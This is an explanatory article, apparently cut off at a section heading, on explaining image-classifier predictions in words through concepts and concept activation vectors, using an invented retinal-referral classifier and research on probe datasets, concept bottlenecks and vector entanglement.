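# Explaining an image classifier's prediction without showing the image: concepts and rules

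## What an explanation must do when the image is withheld

An image classifier is a model trained to assign an image to one of a set of classes. Developers build classifiers to sort medical scans, find pictures that break a website's rules, and tell blind people what is in front of their phone. An explanation of why a classifier assigned a particular class is usually a heatmap, which is the original image with colour laid over the parts that mattered. A heatmap is of little use to a reader who cannot see the image or is not allowed to. Concept-based and rule-based methods give the reason in words instead. They use concepts, which are properties that a person can name, such as "striped" or "haemorrhage", and they produce a list of concepts, a sentence or a rule.

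In an invented example, a diabetes clinic photographs each patient's retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and a classifier labels each photograph "refer" (the patient should see an eye specialist) or "do not refer". Three concepts matter here. Haemorrhages are patches of leaked blood. Microaneurysms are tiny bulges in the smallest vessels, visible as red dots, and often occur in the same eyes as haemorrhages. "Blurred image" is a fault in the photograph rather than the eye, but the clinic's staff marked blurred photographs "refer" in the training data because they could not rule out disease. One patient receives a letter with the words "refer, because of haemorrhages" but no photograph.

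### Inside the classifier

The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of calculations arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, and each later layer takes in the numbers from the layer before it. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one image is its activation. The last layer produces the logit, the raw score for a class, which a fixed formula converts to a probability. If the retinal classifier gives a photograph a logit of 2 for "refer", the usual formula for two classes, 1/(1 + e⁻²), gives a probability of about 0.88.

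It helps to split the network in two at some layer, as *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) does. The lower part, f, turns an image x into an activation a = f(x). The upper part, h, turns that activation into the logit h(a). The gradient of the logit with respect to a gives the rate at which h(a) changes with each number in a. If the rate for one number is 0.5, raising that number by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.05. These rates shift as a changes, so the gradient is a good guide only to small changes.

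A middle layer may produce thousands of these numbers, and none comes with a label such as "haemorrhage". Kim and colleagues treat the problem as one of translating between the pixels and activations the network works with and the concepts people think in. They accept that any translation will be imperfect and will miss some concepts. Their translation uses a concept activation vector, a direction in a layer's activations that separates images with a concept from images without it.

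A local explanation accounts for one prediction, as in the patient's letter. A global explanation accounts for how the classifier predicts a whole class, as in "this classifier refers patients mostly because of haemorrhages". That statement can be correct even if something else led to this patient's referral, so a clinic cannot simply copy the global explanation into every letter.

Explanations also differ in how they are produced. A post-hoc explanation is computed for a classifier that has already been trained. The alternative is to build the explanation into the classifier, as in a concept bottleneck model, which first scores named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores. Kim and colleagues point out that rebuilding takes substantial resources for anyone who already has a model that works well. A post-hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged, but someone then has to show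 that the explanation matches the model's internal workings.

An explanation is faithful if it names what the classifier used to reach its prediction, and plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. "Refer, because of haemorrhages" will convince almost any eye doctor, since bleeding in the retina is a good medical reason to refer. It would be just as convincing if the classifier had responded to blur. Asking readers can therefore measure plausibility, but testing faithfulness requires experiments on the classifier.

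### What a heatmap leaves out

The simplest heatmaps use the gradient, which measures how fast the logit would change with each pixel, and colour the pixels where that rate is highest. Other methods pass the logit backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of it. Both approaches produce a set of locations in the image.

Knowing which part of an image mattered explains only part of a prediction. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe a network that estimates age from faces. It put three people into the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and 60+, and the heatmap marked the eye region each time. The researchers then separated the contributions of individual units inside the network. They traced the youngest prediction to large irises and round eyes, the middle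 one to more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows, and the oldest to heavy wrinkles and tear sacs. These descriptions are the researchers' own reading of sample images and are open to dispute, but even if they are wrong, the heatmaps don't explain why the three predictions differed. The same team found that heatmaps for birds almost always marked the head or upper body, whatever the bird. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes a similar result for celebrity portraits, where the heatmaps looked so alike that they hardly showed whether the network had learned to recognise a beard, lipstick or a suit.

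*Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) collects cases that highlighting cannot express, including reasons that have no location in the image. Colouring an eye does not show whether the prediction was based on tightened lids (a sign of pain) or wide-open ones (a sign of startle). An inspector may accept a wheel rim because every blowhole in it is smaller than half a millimetre, but colouring the blowholes does not show that their size was the reason. Absence is harder still to show because there is nothing to colour. A person may be classified as harmless because he holds no weapon, but a heatmap can at best mark the flower in his hand. Highlighting also fails to show spatial relations, such as windows being above one another in a tower and beside one another in a bungalow. In the retinal example, a heatmap has no particular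 spot to mark for "blurred image" because blur covers the whole photograph.

Heatmaps may not even show which parts of the image the network used. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which networks with random weights gave heatmaps similar to those of trained networks, which should not happen if the heatmap depends on what the network has learned. The older complaint that highlighted pixels are hard to link to meaningful concepts is still the starting point for *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026). Its method draws a heatmap for each concept, so it also needs the image underneath.

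All of this applies to a reader who has the image. Without the image, the patient with the letter sees only a coloured patch a little above the centre of an empty square.

### Readers who do not have the picture

The difficulty is permanent for blind readers, who can perceive neither the photograph nor the heatmap on top of it, as Choudhury (2026) observes in *The Perceptual Gap*. They can, however, hear a verbal explanation or read it in braille. Researchers have paid them little attention. Choudhury searched four main venues for accessibility research and found 147 papers that matched terms for accessibility, machine learning and explainability, but only five were relevant after a manual check. In *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 79 studies of explanation methods and found that most explanations were visual and that evaluations rarely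 included disabled people.

Medical images are withheld to protect privacy, but one popular way to explain a diagnosis is to show the doctor similar cases, which means showing images of other patients. Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis*, tested whether such images can be disguised without losing their medical content. They used photographs of irises, some from patients with glaucoma, an eye disease. On the originals, one network recognised the patient 90% of the time, and another detected glaucoma with an F1 score of 88% (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure). Under the heaviest blur, the F1 score fell to 33%, yet the first network still recognised the patient 19% of the time. A generative network hid the original patient better, but it replaced their identity with another patient's. When the replacement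 was random, the recognition network identified that other patient in about 75% of the images. Averaging several generated images gave the best compromise, but lost the exact features of the original. An explanation in words doesn't show a recognisable eye, but it can still identify a patient if it mentions a rare enough finding.

The law restricts who may view some images. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, worked on classifiers for child sexual abuse material, which only authorised agencies may hold. The researchers could not view the restricted images, so they ran their models on an isolated server and received aggregated results. Automatic detection is also meant to spare human reviewers from seeing such images, and an explanation that required them to look would defeat that purpose.

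Personal photographs are a milder case. *Explain to Me* (Ayci, Özgür and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for assistants that advise a user whether a picture is private or public. It explains the advice through topics with keywords, such as Garden, Nature and Snow for a public picture. The user can see the picture, so the words are a convenience here, but they would be necessary if the explanation had to go to someone who must not see the picture. The classifier sometimes decides partly on the absence of a topic, but the explanation omits such reasons because the team thought them difficult, and possibly unnecessary, to show to the user. Omitting them may well make the explanation easier to read, but it also removes part of what the classifier used.

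Finally, the law can require reasons. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires hosting services to send a "clear and specific statement of reasons" to users whose content they remove, hide or demote as illegal or against their terms. Exceptions include deceptive high-volume commercial content and cases where the service has no contact details for the user. The statement must include the facts and circumstances behind the decision and, where applicable, the use of automated means. Article 17 does not expressly require services to explain how a classifier arrived at its score. But if a platform acts on a classifier's output and then cites "a weapon in the picture", its claim about why it acted can be false.

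The user who posted the picture generally knows what was in it, but other readers of the statement do not. Online platforms must also send their statements to a public database, which does not contain the moderated content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In early September 2026, the front page of the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* gave a total of about 3.8 billion statements over the previous six months, with 43% of decisions fully automated. These figures cover all types of content, with no separate share for images. Anyone who studies the database, like the patient with the letter, has a reason but no picture.

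### What has to be true of "refer, because of haemorrhages"

For the patient's letter to be a correct account of the prediction, three things must hold, and they can fail separately.

If an explanation mentions haemorrhages, the photograph must show them. Models that score concepts sometimes get this wrong. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) includes a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow for which bottleneck models marked some concepts as present by mistake and others as present "correctly" although the image did not show them. The latter count as successes in an accuracy figure, but a reader who relied on the words would imagine something that the photograph does not contain.

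The quantity inside the network labelled "haemorrhages" must also track haemorrhages, not something that often occurs with them, most obviously microaneurysms. A score that responds to microaneurysms will look accurate on most photographs, because most eyes with one have the other, but it will be wrong on an eye that has only one of them. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) presents heatmaps for single concepts which suggest that these models often do not. For concepts such as "bill shape" and "wing pattern", the highlighted areas consistently lay outside the relevant part of the bird, even on training images where the model predicted the concept correctly. Heatmaps have their own weaknesses, so I would treat this evidence only as grounds for suspicion.

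Finally, the prediction must depend on that quantity. Networks carry a good deal of information that they don't use. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) raises this problem for probing, in which researchers train a small separate classifier, or probe, to read a concept off a network's activations. Because the probe learns independently of the network, it may detect a correlation between activation and concept that plays no part in the network's prediction. In the clinic, the photograph could show haemorrhages and the score could track them perfectly, but the image classifier could still have referred the patient because of blur. Testing for this requires changing the haemorrhage score, or the haemorrhages themselves, and checking whether the logit changes.

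The letter reads the same whichever of these fails, but the consequences differ. If a speck of dust on the lens raised the score, the patient now wrongly believes they have a bleed. If microaneurysms raised it, the referral may be sound even though the stated reason is wrong. If the classifier responded to blur, the patient needs a second photograph more than an appointment with a specialist.

An eye doctor looking at the photograph can see within seconds whether there is blood, but nobody can tell from the photograph whether the score tracks haemorrhages in general or whether the prediction depends on the score. Withholding the image therefore removes the only check the reader had.

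Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six people who use AI tools to describe their surroundings. When a tool failed, participants often blamed their own photography, because they could not tell a bad photo from a bad prediction. Some had found ways to check answers without seeing the image. One scans the barcode on a can before asking the tool what the can is, and another takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes an answer that recurs. The study is small, and it concerned generative tools that describe scenes rather than classifiers with a fixed set of classes, but the problem is the same. These checks do not carry over to the clinic, because a retina has no barcode and repeated photographs of the same eye could repeat the same mistake. Choudhury similarly distinguishes the parts of a description that a person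 can verify by touch, hearing or smell from the parts, such as colour, that may be impossible to verify. A retinal haemorrhage clearly belongs to the second group.

People who can see images must therefore do the checking beforehand, mostly on other images. Suppose that graders looked at 100 photographs with a high haemorrhage score and found haemorrhages in 90. The patient then has fair grounds to believe that their own high-scoring photograph shows a haemorrhage, provided it resembles the ones the graders saw. But the graders' findings are no evidence that the classifier referred anyone because of a haemorrhage.

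## Choosing the concepts

Most methods that explain a classifier in words start from a list of concepts, and a concept missing from the list can't appear in the explanation. If the classifier relies on a missing concept, the explanation may attribute its effect to a listed one.

Suppose the retinal classifier refers every blurred photograph and no sharp one. Of the clinic's 1,000 photographs, 200 show haemorrhages. Of those 200, 100 are blurred, compared with 80 of the other 800, so the classifier refers 50% of the photographs with haemorrhages and 10% of those without. An analyst who has haemorrhages on the list but not blur will conclude that haemorrhages make a referral five times as likely, and the letter will give them as the reason. Adding blur to the list exposes the mistake, because haemorrhages make no difference to the referral rate within either the blurred or the sharp photographs.

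In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) measured how an incomplete concept list affects accuracy, using computer-drawn robots of two types. They wrote the rule that decides a robot's type, so they knew which concepts belonged on the list. One concept was whether the feet are pointy or flat. Feet came in ten shapes, but the training images included only six. An annotator working from those images might well list the six shapes separately, so the team trained one concept bottleneck model on such a list and another on the true concepts. They then replaced every concept score with its correct value. On robots with foot shapes missing from the training images, the model with the true concepts was right 91% of the time and the other model 77%, because correcting the scores could not help with feet that its list didn't describe. On the remaining robots, the two models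 were right 93% and 92% of the time.

### Experts, labelled datasets and language models

In medicine, the natural source of concepts is the criteria doctors already use. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and tabulated the ten most used datasets. Two contain skin photographs labelled for seven patterns dermatologists look for, and a third has labels for 48 skin findings. Others cover chest X-rays and knees, but none covers the retina. Labelling is the main expense, because ten concepts require ten judgements per image, while a class label requires one. Expert judgement also varies, and Skirzyński and colleagues mark the concepts in all three skin datasets as subjective.

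Expert criteria describe the disease, so they tend to miss everything else a classifier might use. For example, a classifier for diabetic eye disease might use image blur, which isn't among the textbook signs of the disease.

A probe dataset, a set of images already labelled for concepts, saves that work. The most common choice is Broden, according to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). It combines images from four earlier datasets and has labels for more than 1,190 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, colours, scenes and textures. Broden provides only the concepts its makers chose to label, whatever the classifier was trained on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that any labelled dataset can reveal only concepts that people were already looking for and could define precisely enough to label.

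Language models can write lists of concepts at almost no cost. The pipeline in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) queries a model six times per class. For a dataset of 100 everyday classes, it produced about 26 different concepts per class, and removing long phrases and near-duplicates left about 17. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) also removes any concept that contains a class name, since "looks like a sparrow" would explain nothing about the class "sparrow". Five runs of the first pipeline on the same classes produced lists that overlapped only moderately, so an explanation built on one of these lists depends partly on which run produced it.

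Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) point out in *Concepts from Representations* that language models also propose properties no image can show, such as the taste of a food, and that they do not take into account the training images or what the network can detect. A language model asked about "refer" would probably list signs of disease, as an eye doctor would.

Cleaning the list can make this worse. Gong and colleagues have a language model give low scores to concepts that describe the background, because they regard these as shortcuts, and *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) reports removing background concepts by hand. This makes sense when building a new classifier that should ignore the background, but it is a bad idea when explaining an existing classifier, which may rely on the background.

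After a language model lists the concepts, the images still need to be labelled with them. Many researchers get these labels from a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together and can score how well a phrase fits an image. Debole, Passerini and colleagues compared such labels with reference labels in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). On bird photographs, the best model reached 97% precision (the share of its labels that were right) and 90% recall (the share of the reference labels it found). The best figures were 69% and 67% on celebrity portraits, and about 32% and 30% on simple computer-drawn shapes. The team suspects that the drawn shapes were unlike anything in the models' training data. Retinal photographs may be just as unfamiliar, so a clinic would have to check a sample of the labels by hand.

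In the robot experiment, the source of the labels seems to have mattered more than the source of the list. The standard bottleneck model reached 77.6% accuracy with the annotator's list and correct labels. When a vision-language model labelled the same list, accuracy was 71.9%, and with a list written by a language model it was 72.7%. The comparison is a little uneven because Skirzyński and colleagues used a different kind of bottleneck for the automatic labels.

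### One classifier, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much an explanation depends on the probe dataset. They explained one classifier, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). They tried three methods, and each produced very different explanations with the two datasets.

The simplest method fits a weighted sum of concept labels to the classifier's predictions. When the labels came from the ADE20k dataset, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, but with labels from the Pascal dataset they were plaything and road. Dog was an important concept for the prediction "corn field" with Pascal, but not with ADE20k.

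The second method, NetDissect, labels individual neurons, the units that make up a layer. It compares the parts of the images where a neuron responds strongly with the parts that people have labelled, and gives the neuron the concept that overlaps best. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The paper reports very different labels for 60 of 123 neurons in the main text, but 69 in the appendix. Only seven of the 69 responded strongly to both of their concepts, so most of the disagreement doesn't seem to come from neurons that respond to two unrelated things.

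For the third method, the team computed concept activation vectors (CAVs) for 32 concepts, once with each dataset. They then compared the two vectors for each concept using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity was 0.078 according to the text and 0.087 according to the table, and the 32 individual values in the appendix support the table's figure. The vectors still separated images well within their own dataset, scoring 92% on average for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal, where guessing would give 50%.

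The vectors differ partly because the images do. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. But some of the difference between the vectors may arise because an activation has so many numbers that many different directions can separate a few hundred images equally well. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report how similar vectors from two halves of the same dataset would be. The low similarity therefore shows that the vectors cannot be interchanged, but not how much of the difference comes from the choice of dataset.

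The appendix describes a check on whether probe images suit a classifier. The team retrained only the network's last layer on the probe images to reproduce the classifier's own predictions. The retrained network matched 75.7% of them on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. If the network's full activations cannot reproduce the predictions on these images, an explanation limited to the labelled concepts is unlikely to do better.

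### Concepts that are harder than the class

Explaining the prediction "bathroom" by the presence of a bathtub suggests that the network first recognises the bathtub and then uses it to recognise the bathroom. That is hard to believe if bathtubs are harder to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore trained a simple linear model to detect each concept from a network's activations. They scored it by average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above images without it, and adjusted the score so that rare and common concepts could be compared. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%. The five concepts that mattered most in its explanation were toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). For each of the ten scenes they examined, at least one of the most important concepts was harder to detect than the scene itself. Across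 all of Broden, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes.

The team recommends using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, and calls this condition necessary but not sufficient. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show that it is far from sufficient. They trained a linear detector for each of 148 Broden objects, such as "horse", and collected images without a horse that the detector wrongly accepted. They then trained a second detector to recognise those images, so its training images contained no horses. On average, the second detectors still identified the original concept 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the first detectors and 50% for guessing. A detector can evidently score well by responding to whatever usually surrounds a horse.

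### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also recruited 125 people through Amazon's crowdworking site, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants saw a photograph and ticked the concepts they could find in it. The ticks added up to a score for each of four scenes, and participants then guessed which scene the classifier had predicted. One group saw example images for each scene instead of concepts.

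| Explanation | Participants | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images per scene | 25 | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

Random guessing would give 25%. The researchers chose photographs for which the explanation was correct, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly would have found the right scene every time. Concepts beat examples by less than five points, which could easily be chance, given standard deviations of 24 and 30 points in groups of 25.

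The team also asked participants to choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, and told them that longer explanations matched the classifier more often. Of the participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. The team therefore sets an upper limit of 32, but this reflects a preference among five options by people who could see the picture. The patient with the letter doesn't have to identify concepts in an image, so the recognition figures apply more directly to the graders who label the probe images. They will presumably also miss more concepts when they have more to look for.

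### Checking a list before using it

Some bottleneck models classify accurately even with random strings as their concepts, so high accuracy does not show that a list of concepts is useful. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of the list that needs no concept labels. A vision-language model scores every concept against an image, and a formula turns the 100 highest scores into shares p that add up to 1. The entropy of these shares, −Σ p ln p, is low if a few concepts have most of the total and high if the shares are about equal. Its maximum for 100 concepts is about 4.61. On a set of everyday photographs, concepts written by the language model GPT-3 averaged 3.66, terms from Roman law 4.50 and random strings of letters 4.57.

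The test works less well on fine detail. On bird photographs, attributes that people had labelled by hand had an entropy of 4.31, only slightly below the 4.49 for concepts from Roman law. The test would detect a list from the wrong field, but a clinic is more likely to have a sensible medical list that lacks one important item, and entropy cannot detect that.

### A list for the retinal classifier

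The clinic can begin by asking its eye doctors and the staff who labelled the training photographs. The doctors will name signs of disease such as haemorrhages, microaneurysms and exudates, which are yellowish deposits of leaked fat. The labelling staff will mention blur, and may add dark photographs or dust on the lens if asked what else made them hesitate. The clinic can get more suggestions from a language model, provided it asks for faults in photographs as well as signs of disease. A shortcut that nobody suspects will still be missing from the list, and to find it the clinic would have to start from the classifier's activations instead.

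The probe images should come from the clinic's own archive, taken with the same cameras and of the same kinds of patient as the training photographs. Retraining the last layer shows whether they are suitable, although with only two classes the clinic must compare the result with the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. A random sample will contain few eyes that have haemorrhages without microaneurysms, or the reverse, so the clinic should add some, along with blurred photographs of healthy eyes and sharp ones of diseased eyes. Without these additions, it cannot tell whether a score depends on one concept or on another that usually appears with it.

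Next, the clinic trains a detector for each concept and tests it on new photographs, including the unusual ones. If the detector for microaneurysms is right on 90% of ordinary photographs but does no better than chance on eyes without haemorrhages, it has probably learned to detect bleeding, and the clinic should not use it as a microaneurysm detector. Dropping a concept has the same effect as never listing it, so the clinic should record which concepts it dropped. The classifier might still use one of them because, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out, a linear detector can miss a concept that the network represents in a more complicated way.

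The remaining list should be short enough for graders to label carefully. The clinic can merge "bleeding", "dot haemorrhage" and "blot haemorrhage" into one concept, so graders make two fewer judgements per photograph. If the list is still too long, the clinic can cut signs of disease that rarely appear in its photographs. It should keep blur, even if the eye doctors object that blur is not a medical finding.

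## Locating a chosen concept inside a trained classifier

Once the clinic has labelled photographs, it can look for the concept of a haemorrhage in the numbers the classifier computes. The standard method, proposed by Kim and colleagues, is to fit a concept activation vector (CAV) at one layer of the network.

The clinic runs photographs with and without haemorrhages through the network and records each photograph's activation a at the chosen layer. It then fits a linear separator, defined by a vector v and a number b. To score a photograph, the separator multiplies each number in a by the matching number in v, sums the products (written v · a) and adds b. A good separator gives positive scores to photographs with haemorrhages and negative scores to the others. The activations that score exactly zero form a flat boundary, and the CAV is the vector v, which is perpendicular to this boundary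 and points towards the haemorrhage side.

In some experiments, Kim and colleagues defined a concept with only 30 pictures from a search engine and used random photographs as the images without it. But they warn that any set of pictures yields a vector, even a set chosen at random. A separator with thousands of numbers to work with can often fit meaningless labels perfectly. The clinic must therefore test its separator on photographs it held back, where one fitted to meaningless labels will do no better than chance.

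Another way to check a CAV is to sort other images by their similarity to it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector had encoded business clothes. An eye doctor could do the same check by looking at the clinic's highest- and lowest-scoring photographs.

Suppose, for example, that the layer produces only two numbers. Activations average (4, 2) for photographs with haemorrhages and (1, −2) for those without. The difference is (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). Along this vector, the average photograph with haemorrhages scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, and the average one without scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1. The halfway point is 1.5, so b is −1.5. A new photograph with activation (3, 1) scores 2.6. Adding b gives 1.1, which is positive, so the photograph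 falls on the haemorrhage side of the separator.

### Three ways to fit the vector

The example used the difference of means, which needs only two averages and a subtraction. Logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs) instead choose v and b to minimise the separator's errors. Let y be 1 for an image with the concept and −1 for an image without it, and let s = v · a + b. Logistic regression minimises the sum of ln(1 + e^(−ys)) over all images, so every image has some influence. An SVM minimises the sum of max(0, 1 − ys), which is zero for any image well on the correct side of the boundary. A haemorrhage photograph with s = 3 adds about 0.05 to the first sum and nothing to the second, so the SVM's vector depends mainly on images near the boundary. Both methods usually add a penalty for long vectors, which reduces fitting to chance patterns in the sample.

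Several methods with different names give the same direction, according to Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) in *Concept Activation Vectors*. PatternCAV is the difference of means. FastCAV is the vector from the average of all images to the average of the concept images. When the two groups have equal numbers of images, it is half the difference of means. In the example, the overall average is (2.5, 0), so FastCAV gives (1.5, 2), which has the same unit vector as before. Ridge regression, which fits the labels 1 and −1 by least squares with a penalty on the vector's length, approaches the same direction when the penalty is large. Schnoor and colleagues do not derive this result for logistic regression or SVMs, whose vectors can point in other directions.

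*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) explains one reason. A linear separator can predict very well whether a concept is present and still capture its direction poorly, because the separator also corrects for unrelated signals. Suppose that, in some layer, haemorrhages raise the first number by 1 and leave the second unchanged, while a brighter photograph raises both equally. A separator can cancel out brightness by subtracting the second number from the first, so its vector points along (1, −1). This vector detects haemorrhages very well, but it is not the haemorrhage direction, because haemorrhages don't lower the second number. The difference of means gives the correct direction, (1, 0), provided that the two groups of photographs are equally bright. If the haemorrhage photographs are brighter by enough to add 1 to both numbers, the difference becomes (2, 1), which combines the effects of haemorrhages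 and brightness.

The best method therefore depends on the purpose. To decide whether a photograph shows haemorrhages, the clinic can use whichever separator does best on new photographs. But testing what happens when an activation moves towards "more haemorrhage" requires the right direction, and the difference of means on well-matched photographs is the safer choice. Elisha and colleagues also use the difference of means, citing earlier evidence that it is less affected by disturbances than an SVM is.

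Accuracy on held-out images is rarely enough to choose between mean-based and SVM vectors. *FastCAV* (2025) found its mean-based vectors more accurate than SVM vectors in 43.6% of cases, less accurate in 36.9%, and tied in the rest. The gap exceeded 25 percentage points for only 2.8% of vectors, but at one layer of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, an SVM reached 95% and FastCAV 55%. Since averages take little compute, the clinic can fit both and investigate any concept on which they disagree.

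### Present in the activations but unused

A separator is a probe, so even high accuracy shows only that the concept can be read from the activations, not that the classifier uses it. In the two-number example, let the logit for "refer" be h(a) = 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the two numbers. The average photograph with haemorrhages has a logit of 3.2 − 1.2 = 2, and the average one without has a logit of 0.8 + 1.2 = 2. Moving an activation any distance along the CAV leaves the logit unchanged, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The letter's claim "because of haemorrhages" would therefore be false even if the separator were perfect.

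A network may carry such information as a by-product. The calculations that pick out blood vessels, for example, might also respond to patches of blood.

### A dataset with known reasons

Even an accurate separator can yield a misleading vector. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied three such failures: CAVs that are inconsistent between layers, respond to other concepts, or depend on where in the image the concept appears. They wanted a classifier whose reasons they knew, so they created Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn pictures. Each picture contains four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles" or "spotted cyan triangles", and a picture can belong to several. To assign these classes accurately, a network must be able to tell which properties belong to the same object. The team's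 small network was 99.98% accurate on pictures it had not trained on.

The team used the TCAV score to see how each failure affects an explanation. The score is the share of a class's images for which moving the activation slightly along the CAV would raise the class's logit. Vectors fitted to random images usually score about 0.5, so a score well above that suggests that the concept raises the class's logit.

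### Disagreement between layers

Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs for the same concept, taken from different layers, consistent if adding either one to its layer's activation has the same effect on the network. Let f be the function that maps an activation a₁ at the earlier layer to the activation a₂ at the later one, and let v₁ and v₂ be the CAVs at those layers. Consistency requires f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂ for every image.

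Real networks will almost never meet this condition. Many contain a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose v₁ adds 1 to a number before this step. If the number was 3, the result after the step rises from 3 to 4, but if it was −3, the result stays at 0. No single v₂ can match both a change of 1 and a change of 0. The team proved more generally that consistent vectors exist only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats with every step of v₁, which a network is unlikely to learn.

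Exact equality for every image is a strict standard, and an explanation can be sound without meeting it. On a network trained on everyday photographs, the CAVs for "striped" in neighbouring layers failed the test but agreed more closely than random vectors did. The practical concern is layers that lead to opposite conclusions. On Elements, at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest for 23% of the combinations of concept and class, compared with 14% on the everyday photographs.

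Separator accuracy did not reveal these conflicts. In one network trained on Elements, "cross" appeared to count in favour of a class at one layer and against it at the next, although the separators for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer the team used. "Striped" seemed to matter for "tiger" only at the last layer tested. Vectors from different layers probably capture different aspects of a concept. When the team generated images to match the CAVs for "car", early layers produced box-like shapes and later layers produced recognisable car parts.

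Fitting the CAV at several layers and comparing the conclusions shows whether they depend on the layer. If haemorrhages appear to favour referral at one layer and oppose it at another, the clinic has no good reason to print one result over the other.

### Entanglement with other concepts

A CAV is entangled with another concept if it also gives higher scores to images that contain that concept. The formal definition requires every image with the other concept to score higher than every image without it. Real data rarely meet this condition, so the team compared the score distributions and the cosine similarity between CAVs.

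One experiment used networks trained on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also be green or blue. In the third, every red object was a triangle and every triangle was red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity in the first version and a little in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

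For the third result, the probe images followed the same restrictions as the training images, so the pictures of red objects were also pictures of triangles. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" would therefore have been nearly the same whatever the network had learned. The experiment shows that entanglement occurs when concepts appear together, but not how much of it comes from the network and how much from the probe images.

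The second version shows the effect on an explanation. "Red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", to which colour is irrelevant. About half of the 5,000 test images contained a striped triangle, and the network missed none of them, so it evidently did not require red. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use red at all. This is likely but not certain. Every striped red object in that dataset was a triangle, so a network could have treated red as extra evidence without making a mistake. Detecting this would have required an image of a striped red square.

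A concept's CAV can also encode the absence of other concepts. In Elements, the vector for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so it represented something like "red, and neither blue nor green".

The clinic should expect haemorrhages and microaneurysms to be entangled. Suppose photographs with only microaneurysms have an average activation of (4, −1) in the two-number layer. Their average score along the haemorrhage vector (0.6, 0.8) is 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6, just above the threshold of 1.5, so the separator would classify a typical eye with only microaneurysms as having haemorrhages. If the clinic instead uses these photographs as the images without haemorrhages, the difference between the averages becomes (4, 2) − (4, −1) = (0, 3), and the unit vector becomes (0, 1). Along this new vector, healthy eyes average −2, eyes with only microaneurysms −1, and eyes with haemorrhages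 2.

To check for entanglement, the clinic can compute the similarity between every pair of CAVs and compare it with what the eye doctors expect. A mismatch may point to a fault in the images. On everyday photographs, the CAV for "sidewalk" resembled the one for "hedge", and many of the hedge pictures showed a path or road. Elisha and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting vectors to the part of an image that contains the concept. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) instead describes a method meant to separate difference-of-means vectors that are already correlated. If two CAVs remain similar with well-separated photographs, the network may represent the two findings together, and the letter should name both.

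### Dependence on position

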